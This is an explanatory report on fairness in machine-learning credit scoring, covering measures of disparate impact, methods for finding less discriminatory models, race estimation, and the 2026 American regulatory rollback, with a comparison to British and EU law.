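| Boosted trees, bureau and bank data | 0.885 | 68.2% |

Switching to boosted trees raised approvals by 2.5 percentage points, five times as much as adding bank data did. The model that used both was the most accurate for every racial, income and credit-history group. Among people with low or moderate incomes, the most consistent benefit was fewer loans to those who later defaulted, which fits Blattner and Nelson's simulation.

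These small gains don't settle how useful bank data is, because the study included few of the people such data might help most. Everyone in it already had a bank account, a loan and a credit score. Zhao and Cochran believe the gains would be larger for people with little or no credit history, but say they can't confirm this with their data. They also used the bank data only as 1,976 hand-built features, so the study doesn't test whether a network would find more in the same records.

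Bank records, like credit files, can be too short to use. Zhao and Cochran dropped 31% of their original sample because the records lacked six months of history from a main current account. Some of these people may have banked elsewhere. Dropping them tilted the sample slightly further towards people with good credit and higher incomes, so the people dropped were probably somewhat worse off than those who remained. A lender that relies on bank data will help people with a thin credit file and a full bank record, but can do little for people whose credit and bank records are both thin.

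The evidence for young businesses is more direct. FinRegLab (2025) analysed more than 38,000 small-business loans from two online lenders and found that cash-flow data were particularly useful for assessing early-stage companies.

### Errors that lenders never see

A lender learns whether an applicant would have repaid only if it makes the loan. Suppose a model estimates a 15% default risk for 10,000 applicants with thin files, and the lender, which breaks even at 10%, refuses them all. If their true risk is 6%, the lender has turned away thousands of good customers, but its records show no mistake. If the model had instead estimated 6% when the true risk was 15%, the lender would soon have noticed the losses. Errors against a group can therefore last longer than errors in its favour. The audit by Coots and colleagues measured profits on loans the platform had made, so it could not show whether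 the platform refused good borrowers.

Past approvals can also make a group look safer than it is. Suppose a lender's staff used to accept people with thin files only if they had large savings, but did not record the savings. Those borrowers repaid well, so a model trained on their loans will treat thin files as safe and accept people with no savings.

Reject inference is meant to fill in the missing outcomes. In one version, the model labels some of the refused applicants and is then retrained on those labels. Shoeibi and colleagues cite a method of this kind from 2020. Such a method can make better use of the refused applicants' features, but it can't show how they would have repaid. If the model labels 15% of the thin-file applicants as defaulters, retraining will tend to confirm that estimate.

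A lender can learn more about refused applicants by checking how they handled their other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did. In their data, 91% of refused mortgage applicants had some other credit product. This method can't cover the remaining 9%, who have the least information on file.

Researchers can use changes in a bank's leniency to estimate how often borrowers near the cutoff default. American banks lend more in poorer areas just before regulators examine them under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages such lending. If a bank makes ten extra loans before an examination and has three extra defaults, the borrowers it would normally have refused default at a rate of 30%. Using this method, Blattner and Nelson estimated default rates near the cutoff of 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. The estimates are imprecise, but Blattner and Nelson found no sign that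 banks held minority applicants to a stricter standard, so accuracy can be unequal even where the standard is the same.

The most direct remedy is to approve a few refused applicants at random. Suppose the lender picks 200 of the 10,000 and, as before, earns 100 on each repaid loan and loses 900 on each default. If the true risk is 15%, about 30 people default and the lender loses 10,000. If it is 6%, about 12 default and the lender earns 8,000. Twelve defaults out of 200 would put the true rate between roughly 3% and 10%, enough to show that the model's 15% was too high. When the lender retrains the model, it can count each of these loans 50 times so that the 200 represent all 10,000 applicants.

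Two hundred loans can correct an average, but they are too few to train a transaction model to identify safe histories. To compare groups, the lender would need a sample from each. Random approvals also don't make thin files more informative. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) note in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* that learning by random exploration can raise ethical concerns, and give the example of deciding bail by a coin flip. In lending, people who default end up with debts and a worse credit record. The lender can limit this harm by keeping loans small or by excluding applicants with very high predicted risk, though it learns nothing about the applicants it excludes.

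Lenders with transaction models have two advantages here. The first round of training doesn't need repayment outcomes, so it can include refused applicants' bank records if the lender can legally keep them. And a bank that refuses an existing customer a higher limit, as Nubank might, can still see whether the customer keeps up with payments under the existing limit, though not whether they would have managed the higher one.

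Blattner and Nelson warn of a feedback loop like the one described earlier, because people who can't borrow don't build a repayment history. Valdrighi and colleagues model lending in which repaying a loan raises an applicant's score and defaulting lowers it. They find that giving more weight to fairness can eventually leave both the lender and the disadvantaged group better off. In the version that never lowers any group's approval rate, this happens if disadvantaged applicants accepted at the lender's break-even point later cost it less than they would have if refused. Whether that holds for people with thin files depends on how many of them repay, which a lender can't observe if it refuses them all.

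## Measuring disparate impact and searching for a less unequal model

A lender that wants to treat groups more equally has to choose a measure of inequality and then look for a model that does better on it. The French financial supervisor ACPR (2026) distinguishes between disparity, bias and discrimination, and stresses that a disparity is not necessarily discrimination, which also depends on norms and context. A statistical measure can therefore establish only that a disparity exists.

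### Three measures for 200 applicants

Suppose a model gives each of 200 applicants a predicted default risk of either 5% or 30%. The lender approves everyone at 5% and refuses everyone at 30%. Unlike a real lender, we also know which of the refused applicants would have repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Predicted risk 5% (approved) | 76 repay, 4 default | 38 repay, 2 default |
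| Predicted risk 30% (refused) | 14 repay, 6 default | 42 repay, 18 default |
| Overall default rate | 10% | 20% |

The adverse impact ratio is the approval rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the comparison group. The lender approves 40% of group B and 80% of group A, so the ratio is 0.5. Analysts often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, a threshold that comes from American employment guidelines.

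The equal opportunity difference compares approval rates only among people who would repay. The lender approves 38 of the 80 people in group B who would repay (47.5%) and 76 of the 90 in group A (84.4%), a difference of −0.37.

Calibration by group means that people with the same predicted risk default at the same rate whichever group they belong to. This model meets that standard exactly. Among applicants with a predicted risk of 5%, 4 of 80 default in group A and 2 of 40 in group B. Among those at 30%, 6 of 20 default in group A and 18 of 60 in group B.

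So one model is flawless on one measure and very unequal on the other two. This conflict would remain even if the lender could predict perfectly who would default. It would then approve every good borrower, 90 in group A and 80 in group B, but the adverse impact ratio would still be only 0.89.

A lender that refuses everyone above a 10% risk also cannot satisfy all three measures here. Suppose it approved equal numbers from each group and equal shares of their good borrowers. Group B has only eight-ninths as many good borrowers as group A, so at least one in nine of its approved members (11%) would default. With calibrated scores and a 10% cutoff, no more than 10% could default. A looser cutoff would remove this contradiction, but the lender could then satisfy all three measures only if the scores happened to be distributed in exactly the right way.

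The choice of measure therefore determines which models look acceptable. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how American lenders test for discrimination. Several described using adverse impact ratios or the gap between groups' average scores, scaled by the spread of scores. But one lawyer's institution compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and considered a model low-risk if it did not widen the disparity. The model in the table would pass that test, since it predicts default rates of 10% for group A and 20% for group B.

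The adverse impact ratio is the easiest of the three measures to calculate because it needs no repayment outcomes. Equal opportunity and calibration need outcomes for refused applicants, which lenders rarely have. But the ratio can hide large relative differences in refusal rates when a lender approves nearly everyone. Approval rates of 98% and 96% give a ratio of 0.98, although the second group is refused twice as often. *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem on artificial payment data, where some large gaps between men and women showed up only when the difference in error rates was divided by the larger rate.

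### A large gap at one lender

The study by Alcarva, cited earlier for its accuracy figures, also measured equality by comparing outcomes for a group it defines by ethnicity and socioeconomic position. Of the 20,000 applications, 15.2% ended in default within 12 months.

| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| After reweighing | 1.1 points lower | 0.85 |
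| After adversarial training | 0.765 | 0.84 |

At these ratios, a lender that approved 60% of the comparison group would approve about 40% of the disadvantaged group with the logistic regression, 35% with the neural network and 51% after reweighing. Different default rates can't fully explain the gap, because even among people who would repay, the logistic regression approved the disadvantaged group 16.5 percentage points less often than the comparison group.

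The study compares models and does not test features learned from raw transactions. The abstract says that the logistic regression excluded sensitive attributes, but it does not list the inputs or say whether the neural network had the same ones. It also does not say which model lost the 1.1 points or how many applicants each model approved. The number approved matters because a model can improve its ratio simply by approving more people.

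Other studies give less reason to expect that the harm will be so large or so easy to reduce. The approval rates that Fuster and colleagues reported for American mortgages imply that the random forest was very slightly more equal than logistic regression, with a ratio for Black borrowers of 0.87 compared with 0.86. Moldovan (2022) tested 12 methods of reducing bias in credit scoring on five fairness measures, and found it difficult to make models fairer without losing accuracy and profit. The size of the trade-off evidently varies between data sets, so a lender has to measure it on its own data.

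A better ratio can also hide worse decisions. Caro and Gillis (2024) warn that narrowing a gap in outcomes may widen the gap in accuracy if the extra loans go to vulnerable borrowers whose risk the lender can barely judge. Their simulation suggests that lenders can balance the two aims, so any comparison should include accuracy within each group as well as the ratio.

### Why equally accurate models can differ

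Accuracy depends on how many mistakes a model makes, regardless of which applicants they affect. Suppose each group has 500 applicants. The lender has already approved 250 from group A and 175 from group B, and has money for 50 more loans. Each group has 50 borderline applicants, all with a 10% risk of default. One model picks 40 from group A and 10 from group B, while another picks 25 from each. The extra loans would lead to five expected defaults under either model, but the adverse impact ratio would be 0.64 under the first and 0.73 under the second.

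Which of these models a lender gets can depend on chance, because training involves random choices such as which records to use and in what order. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) retrained logistic regressions, random forests and boosted trees thousands of times on public data about incomes, employment and mortgages. The gap in selection rates between groups often varied by about 20% from the most to the least equal model, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%.

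Each model was trained on part of a sample of only 3,000 records. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands or millions of records, which should make retrained models more alike, so Hays and colleagues do not expect their figures to apply directly to the industry.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) proves that unequal default rates make a gap in approval rates unavoidable only for extremely accurate models. In the table of 200 applicants, a perfect model could equalise approvals by refusing ten good borrowers in group A. It would then approve 160 of the 170 good borrowers and no defaulters. The actual model approves only 114 good borrowers and 6 defaulters, so it is far less accurate than a model would have to be for a gap to be unavoidable.

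This proof shows that a more equal set of decisions exists, but it doesn't show that anyone could find it from the information in applicants' files. Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least unequal model can take an impractical amount of computation, although a lender with full information could efficiently find one that comes very close.

### How lenders search, and when they can stop

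A less discriminatory alternative is another model that serves the lender's purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. Most of the lenders described to Black and colleagues look for alternatives by removing one input at a time and retraining the model. A few build thousands of candidate models with different designs, keep those within 1–2% of the best performance, and choose the fairest.

FinRegLab's *Summary of Disparate Impact Usability Results* reports that the simpler method, dropping the features that diagnostic tools had flagged as causes of disparities, did not produce less discriminatory models. This is unsurprising if the remaining features carry much of the same information.

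Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, search more directly. They set fixed limits on how often a formula may approve bad borrowers and how often it may refuse good ones, and look for the formula within those limits that has the smallest gap between groups. Their method works with linear formulas such as scorecards, and they tested it on consumer finance data.

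If a lender searches by retraining at random, it needs a rule for stopping. Hays and colleagues let the lender set a cost c for training one more model and a value b for each unit by which the gap shrinks. The search should continue as long as

b × (expected reduction in the gap from one more model) > c

The lender does not know the expected reduction, but it can calculate an upper limit. After 99 models, the next one has on average a 1 in 100 chance of having the smallest gap, because each of the 100 is equally likely to have it. If the smallest gap so far is 10 percentage points, no model can reduce it by more than 10, so the expected reduction is at most about 0.1 points. The published rule is more cautious because its limit has to hold with high confidence whenever the lender chooses to stop. In the tests, further reductions were tiny after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than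 10. Following the rule typically meant training tens of models more than necessary.

The lender should then check the chosen model on new records, since the smallest of many measured gaps is partly due to chance. Laufer and colleagues retrained a random forest up to 100 times on a public income data set and picked the model with the smallest gap. That model's gap was also smaller on new records, with no loss in performance. They found such reductions in only some of their tests, so a lender can't count on getting one.

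Lenders also disagree about how much accuracy to give up. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three standards that recur in practice. An alternative may qualify if its accuracy is within one or two percentage points of the current model's, if the difference is within statistical error, or if it still beats an earlier version of the lender's system. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) finds similar variation in the legal wording, from "equally effective" to "comparably effective".

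A model can fail one of these standards and meet another. If Alcarva's adversarial training started from the neural network, it lowered AUC by 2.7 points, more than the first standard allows. But the resulting AUC of 0.765 is still higher than the logistic regression's 0.734, so the model would meet the third standard if the lender had previously used that regression. A tolerance of one or two points is very generous for learned features, which improved Nubank's AUC by only about one point in total. Nubank's older model would therefore qualify as an alternative if it proved more equal.

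*Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (2024) argues that new kinds of data may help disadvantaged applicants prove that they are creditworthy. If that is right, a transaction model could be the less discriminatory alternative to a scorecard.

The business side of a lender usually makes the final choice of model, and Black and colleagues heard of modelling teams that would accept almost no loss of performance. One vendor described modellers who would reject an alternative with a KS statistic of 0.49 because the original had 0.50. The same vendor said that lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. A lender that accepts such a loss as its customers change has little basis for rejecting a smaller one that would reduce a disparity.

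### Reweighing, adversarial training and separate cutoffs

Lenders can also aim for a more equal model instead of waiting for chance to produce one. Reweighing changes how much each past customer counts in training. Each record gets the weight

(share of customers in the group × share of customers with the outcome) / share of customers with both

For the 200 applicants above, this gives:

| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
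|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 90 | 0.94 | 85 |
| Group A, defaulted | 10 | 1.50 | 15 |
| Group B, repaid | 80 | 1.06 | 85 |
| Group B, defaulted | 20 | 0.75 | 15 |

Both groups now appear to default at 15%, so knowing only a person's group no longer helps the model predict default. But the true rates are still 10% and 20%, so the model will tend to overstate risk in group A and understate it in group B. Narrowing the gap in approvals this way makes the model less well calibrated within each group.

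Adversarial training adds a second network that tries to guess each applicant's group from the credit model's score. The credit model learns to minimise

its own error in predicting default − λ × the second network's error in guessing the group

where the lender chooses λ. A larger λ makes scores more alike across groups and usually less accurate. As described earlier, a similar contest over the learned features themselves often leaves group information behind. Here the aim is more modest, because only the final score has to stop revealing the group. The method suits neural networks, but ordinary boosted trees offer no slope along which the second network's error could correct them.

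Using a separate cutoff for each group changes the decisions without changing the model. In the example, the lender could approve 40 of the 60 applicants in group B with a 30% risk, which would raise the adverse impact ratio to 1 and shrink the equal opportunity difference to about −0.02. If each repaid loan earns 100 and each default loses 900, as in the earlier examples, the original approvals earn 6,000 and the 40 extra loans lose 8,000. The loss would be smaller if many refused applicants were only just above the cutoff. But separate cutoffs openly treat applicants differently because of their group, since the lender would refuse people in group A while approving people in group B with the same predicted risk.

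| Method | When the lender needs group data | Suitable models | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Training | Nearly all | Distorts predicted risks |
| Adversarial training | Training | Neural networks | Accuracy depends heavily on λ |
| Separate cutoffs | Every decision | All | Same risk, different decision |

Reweighing looks like the best starting point because it is simple and works with most models. In Alcarva's study, it also achieved a slightly better ratio than adversarial training, and a higher AUC if both methods started from the neural network. Using one cutoff for everyone avoids different treatment, but moving it changes the ratio only by approving more or fewer people.

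Lenders could also target inequality in how much effort rejected applicants need to win approval. Fang and colleagues added a training penalty for the extra effort that rejected women needed. The simpler version cut this gap by more than half with modest changes in predictions. A version that also accounted for how one financial change can cause others cut the gap by over 90% but raised expected losses.

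Some American lenders avoid all these methods because they fear that any use of group data in building a model is itself disparate treatment. Many keep the data from the modellers. One engineer told Black and colleagues that modellers would learn only that they had to change a model, without seeing the analysis behind the request. Another institution gives modellers a tool that measures disparity but limits how often they can use it, so that they can't work out the group data from repeated tests.

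### A search without named features

A transaction model has no named features to drop, and dropping one of its learned features would achieve little if the others carry the same information. But reweighing, adversarial training and separate cutoffs don't need feature names, so using learned features mainly prevents lenders from searching by dropping features, a method FinRegLab found ineffective.

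Training compute is a greater obstacle. Hays and colleagues could train a model for about $0.00004, but a full training run at Nubank takes seven days, so 60 runs on the same machines would take 420 days. A lender would have to divide the search into parts that need less compute.

The lender could keep the network fixed and refit only the formula that turns the network's list of numbers into a default risk, weighting past customers differently each time. It could also blend the transaction model's score with that of a model using named features. Varying the transaction model's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points would give eleven candidates without retraining. These searches take little computation, but they can't change what the network extracts from the records.

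For that, the lender would have to remove a whole source or field, such as payment descriptions, and retrain the model. It could first try this on a small network with a sample of customers, as Nubank did when it tested the contribution of each part of its model. However, a change that narrows the gap in a small model may not narrow it in a large one.

In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) estimate a curve showing the lowest prediction error a model could achieve at each size of gap between groups. They derive a formula for how this curve shifts as models and training data grow, fit it to as few as seven small models, and use it to predict the curve for a large one. If the lender's model lies well above the predicted curve, a more equal model with the same error should exist.

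The method is designed for people who are suing a company and can't afford to train a rival model, but a lender could use it before paying for a full search. It doesn't produce the better model, and its designers have tested it only on artificial data. No lender appears to have published any search for a less unequal version of a transaction model used in credit.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

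All these measures and methods require data on who belongs to which group. Outside mortgages, American lenders usually estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. According to Black and colleagues, it became an industry standard after the CFPB published a paper on it.

The method starts with the racial makeup of people who have the applicant's surname and adjusts for where the applicant lives. Suppose half the people with that surname are Black and half are white, and the share of Black Americans who live in the applicant's area is three times the share of white Americans who do. The odds that the applicant is Black are then 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

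Mistakes in labelling applicants' race make the groups' measured approval rates closer than the true rates. Suppose a lender approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If 20% of those labelled Black are white and 5% of those labelled white are Black, the measured approval rates are 79% for white applicants and 64% for Black applicants, and the ratio rises to 0.81. The lender would wrongly conclude that it had passed the 0.8 threshold. Greenwald and colleagues found this kind of understated disparity in small-business lending, as described earlier.

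That calculation assumes that labelling mistakes are unrelated to creditworthiness. But Black people who live in mostly white areas are more likely to be labelled white, and they may have higher incomes. Those correctly labelled Black would then be poorer on average than Black applicants as a whole, which would make the gap look too large. Fang and colleagues cite mortgage research in which the choice of estimation method substantially changed the measured gap in loan prices. They also cite a method that calculates the range of gaps consistent with the available data, which would show the uncertainty better than a single ratio.

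A search that relies on estimated race is also risky if the transaction model's inputs reveal where customers live. The search could then favour a model that approves more people in mostly Black areas, including their white residents, while refusing more Black applicants elsewhere. The estimated ratio would improve even if the true ratio did not. A lender could check for this by asking a sample of applicants to volunteer their race, though those who answer may differ from those who don't.

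Transaction records also make group labels less certain because, as Kamalaruban and colleagues point out, several people may use one account. A couple's joint account contains both partners' spending, so labelling its history as a man's or a woman's would be partly wrong.

### What went wrong in the Mastercard study

The card network Mastercard took these problems to a group of researchers in 2024. The Alan Turing Institute's *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes their tests on a million artificial customers, each with 20 spending features. The models predicted whether a customer would start spending in one of nine industries, or how much they would spend there. The results are therefore not direct evidence about default, and are more useful as examples of how fairness tests can mislead.

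The demographic data came from another company, which had estimated customers' ethnicity. Ethnicity was missing for about 30% of customers, sex for 3% and age for 0.02%. If the customers without a recorded ethnicity differ from the rest, even a correct calculation on the remaining 70% will give the wrong gap between ethnic groups.

The researchers tested for proxies by predicting age group from the spending features. Their model was 72.13% accurate, while always guessing the larger group would have been 72.09% accurate. It identified only 519 of the 55,611 people in the smaller group, so its accuracy is weak evidence for the strong connection they reported. For sex, accuracy was 59.64% against 55.6% for guessing, a real but weak signal. AUC would have been a better measure for both tests, because always giving the same answer scores only 0.5.

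A model can also look fair because it has no predictive power. One logistic regression was equally accurate for men and women but did no better than chance. Likewise, a lender that approved applicants by lottery would have an adverse impact ratio close to 1.

Corrections improved some measures and worsened others. In one test, the researchers counted a failure whenever a group's result differed from that of white men over 40 by more than 20%. Their correction reduced the failures from five to four, but created a new one for age.

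In another test, the model received each customer's sex, age and ethnicity. In the industry with the most new customers, it then identified 40% of them, up from 37%. The Alan Turing Institute presents this as early evidence that using such data may improve fairness. However, the model also predicted new spending for 27% of all customers, up from 24%, and a smaller share of those predictions were right. A credit model could improve its adverse impact ratio in the same way, by approving more people in every group and accepting more defaults. To rule this out, a lender should compare candidate models at the same overall approval rate.

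## When an unintended disparity is unlawful

American courts use a three-step test to decide whether an unintended disparity between groups is unlawful. The claimant must show that a policy burdens a protected group disproportionately. The lender can then defend the policy by showing that it serves a legitimate business need. If the lender succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

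### An invented model in court

A hypothetical online lender uses a transaction model for personal loans. It has 5,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 belong to an ethnic minority (group B). A consultant retrains the model without payment descriptions and sets the cutoff so that both versions approve 3,450 applicants. As in earlier examples, a repaid loan earns 100 and a default loses 900.

| | Current model | Without descriptions |
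|---|---|---|
| Approved, group A | 3,000 of 4,000 (75%) | 2,880 of 4,000 (72%) |
| Approved, group B | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 570 of 1,000 (57%) |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Expected defaults | 138 | 145 |
| Expected profit | 207,000 | 200,000 |

The disparity is easy to show, but the claimant also has to identify the policy that causes it. With a scorecard, that policy could be a single rule, such as awarding points for years at the same address. With the transaction model, the cause may be spread over hundreds of unnamed learned features. In employment cases, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 lets a claimant challenge a whole decision process if its parts can't be analysed separately. A court could treat the transaction model the same way. The lender might still blame something outside the model, such as a minimum-income rule, so the claimant should compare only applicants who met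 that rule.

At the second step, the lender argues that the model predicts default. A court can ask why a named input should be related to repayment, but for learned features the lender can offer little beyond test results. Those results should be reported separately for group B. A model with an overall AUC of 0.81 might reach only 0.62 in group B, and its predictive accuracy would then be a weak justification for refusing so many of the group's members.

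At the third step, the alternative approves 120 more people in group B and costs the lender 3.4% of its profit. Under the old official comment on Regulation B, the test was whether less disparate means could "reasonably" achieve the lender's business need "as well". A strict judge could reject the alternative because it earns less, while another could decide that "reasonably" allows a slightly lower profit. The claimant would need the lender's records and network to build such an alternative. If the lender has already searched for alternatives, its own files may contain the best evidence against it.

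### Why the CFPB dropped the test

This claim would fail under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), however large the gap. The final rule of 22 April, which took effect on 21 July, deletes the three-step test that Regulation B had recognised since 1977 and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for it.

The main reason is the wording of the credit statute. The test for unintended disparities comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court rejected diploma and test requirements that kept Black workers out of jobs without measuring whether they could do the work. In later cases, the Court looked for words about consequences in each statute. Employment law covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the Fair Housing Act forbids making a home "otherwise" unavailable. The credit statute only prohibits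 discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The CFPB concludes that this phrase refers to a lender's reasons, and criticises the 1977 rule for relying on congressional reports instead of the statute.

The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that *Griggs* used the words "on the basis of" and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind. A 1976 Senate report supports the second point, since it said that courts could look at the effects of a creditor's practices. But the argument from the phrase alone is weak, because *Griggs* used it interchangeably with "because of".

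Critics have a better argument based on the part of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans. Like the credit statute, it doesn't mention consequences, yet the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that it allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB answers that the same section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination. The credit statute's exemptions, such as permission to ask about marital status, instead protect conduct that might otherwise count as intentional discrimination. This difference is real, and the Supreme Court also relied on the appraiser exemption. But the bureau concedes in a footnote that Congress added that exemption well after the original section, so it is weak evidence of what the original words meant.

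Both sides also cite past rulings, which favour the critics, but less strongly than NCLC's account suggests. NCLC describes 50 years of consistent interpretation by courts and regulators. The CFPB counts only two federal appeals courts that accepted such claims under the credit statute, both with little analysis, and two more that assumed the claims were possible without deciding. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the first two decisions on other grounds.

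The bureau also worries that lenders will balance approvals by race to avoid claims, which could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) objects that the bureau gives no example of this from five decades of enforcement. The complaint points instead to changes such as adjusting how lenders count untaxed income. A tax-free disability benefit of 2,000 leaves a person with more to spend than a taxed salary of 2,000, so a lender that adjusts for tax can help people on benefits without considering anyone's race.

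### Two lawsuits and a second agency

Since *Loper Bright* (2024), federal courts have had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading, so the rule does not settle what the Act means. A refused borrower can still bring a disparate impact claim under the Act, but would have to persuade the court that the CFPB's reading is wrong. A borrower who wins that argument may still not be compensated for a refusal made while the rule was in force, because the Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down.

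The National Fair Housing Alliance, the nonprofit Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May to challenge the bureau's revised ECOA rule. BLDS provides statistical analysis to financial institutions and other clients, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). SolasAI makes software for finding and reducing bias in credit models. The plaintiffs dispute the bureau's reading of the statute. They also say it allowed only 32 days for comments, over Thanksgiving, and failed to answer important objections. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the proposal, which the bureau adopted unchanged.

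The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, and the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, which may well agree with the CFPB. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October. Neither case appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026.

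The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act against many nonbank lenders, has also given up these claims. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* dates the decision to 7 August 2026. The commission voted 2–0, and the FTC announced that it had agreed to loosen or change obligations from three earlier settlements involving car dealers.

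*Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* argues that nearly every policy affects some groups more than others, so lenders can reliably avoid liability only by balancing outcomes across groups. This fairly describes the first step of the disparate-impact test, but the other two steps are meant to separate justified disparities from avoidable ones. The commission argues, however, that the business defence offers little protection in practice.

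It also criticizes estimating race from surnames and addresses, citing high error rates for minorities. The errors are real, but in the small-business study described earlier they hid racial gaps instead of exaggerating them. *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, from the advocacy group Free Press, disputes the commission's claim that it never had authority to bring such cases.

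### Could knowingly keeping a proxy count as intent?

Disparate treatment remains unlawful, and a claimant can prove it without an admission of intent. The FTC says it will still look for discriminatory motives behind neutral policies. The CFPB's new comment also covers neutral criteria that act as proxies, if someone "designed or applied" them with the intention of helping or harming people because of a protected characteristic. A network can learn to recognise ethnicity while predicting default without anyone intending it to, but its owner's intent could come into question if the owner discovers this and keeps using the network.

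The lender could cite *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about Massachusetts's preference for military veterans in public jobs. The state knew that nearly all the veterans were men. The Supreme Court upheld the preference because the state had adopted it despite its effect on women, not because of it. By that standard, a lender that keeps a proxy only because it predicts default does not intend to discriminate.

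The applicant could cite *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), which concerned an employer that charged women more for pensions because women live longer on average. The average was correct and nobody alleged hostility, but the court still found unlawful treatment based on sex. A lender that entered ethnicity into its model because ethnicity predicted default would have the same problem. If a network reconstructs ethnicity and the final formula adds two points of risk for one group, an applicant in that group is no better off than if the lender had entered ethnicity directly.

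The Act requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages. Critics took this to mean that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answered that the phrase may distinguish degrees of intent, such as purposeful and knowing, and that reckless disregard for the law is also intentional. An applicant could also use this reasoning to argue that a lender acted knowingly once its own test had shown that the model penalised a group. The lender would reply that knowing about an effect is different from knowing that one is breaking the law.

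I think knowledge alone would probably not be enough under the new comment, but it would be strong evidence if the lender had no good reason to keep the proxy. The invented lender can point to the 7,000 it would lose by switching. If the fairer version earned just as much, a court would want to know why the lender had rejected it. No court appears to have decided this question for learned features.

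The Act lets a statistically sound scoring system consider age, but the system may not count old age, which Regulation B defines as 62 or older, against an applicant. The provision is easy to apply to a scorecard with a line for age, but it doesn't address a network that infers age from pension payments and lowers the applicant's score as a result, without receiving a date of birth.

### Home loans and state law

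The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over mortgages, other loans secured on a home, and loans for home improvements. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on such claims, but NCLC points out that the right to bring them rests on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. The Act covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, disability and family status. It does not cover age or marital status, both of which researchers have predicted from transaction records. If the CFPB's reading stands, a card issuer that unintentionally rejects older applicants more often because of its model faces no federal disparate impact claim.

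State law fills part of this gap. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules that apply to lending as well as employment and housing. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026.

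Massachusetts has already applied its law to automated underwriting. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general. One of its models used the average default rate of borrowers from each applicant's college, which, according to the state, penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The state also alleged that Earnest had not properly tested its models for such effects, and the settlement requires it to do so. A settlement sets no precedent, but this one suggests that failing to look for a disparity can itself expose a lender to legal claims.

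The state could point to the college default rate because it was a named input. A transaction model could learn much the same thing from tuition payments that name the college, but an investigator would find no column for it. The investigator could instead replace only the college's name in real payment records and see how the scores change.

### Indirect discrimination in Britain and the EU

British law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits a practice that applies to everyone but puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. EU directives from 2000 and 2004 apply much the same test to ethnic origin and sex when companies offer goods and services, including loans. The directives do not cover age in lending, though some national laws do.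 The British Act largely exempts financial services from its age rules, but a lender that uses age to assess risk must rely on relevant information from a source it can reasonably rely on.

European law requires the lender to prove more than American law does. In the United States, the claimant usually has to show that a better alternative exists. Under the British and EU tests, the lender has to justify the practice, and that justification can fail if a less harmful practice would achieve the same aim. The hypothetical lender would therefore have to explain why it needed payment descriptions when it could approve 120 more people in group B without them. A British court would also weigh the harm to those applicants against the 7,000 in profit.

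In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic minority civil servants had passed a promotion test less often than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. The British Supreme Court held that they did not have to explain the gap. A refused borrower should likewise be able to challenge a transaction model without working out which of its unnamed learned features caused the disadvantage.

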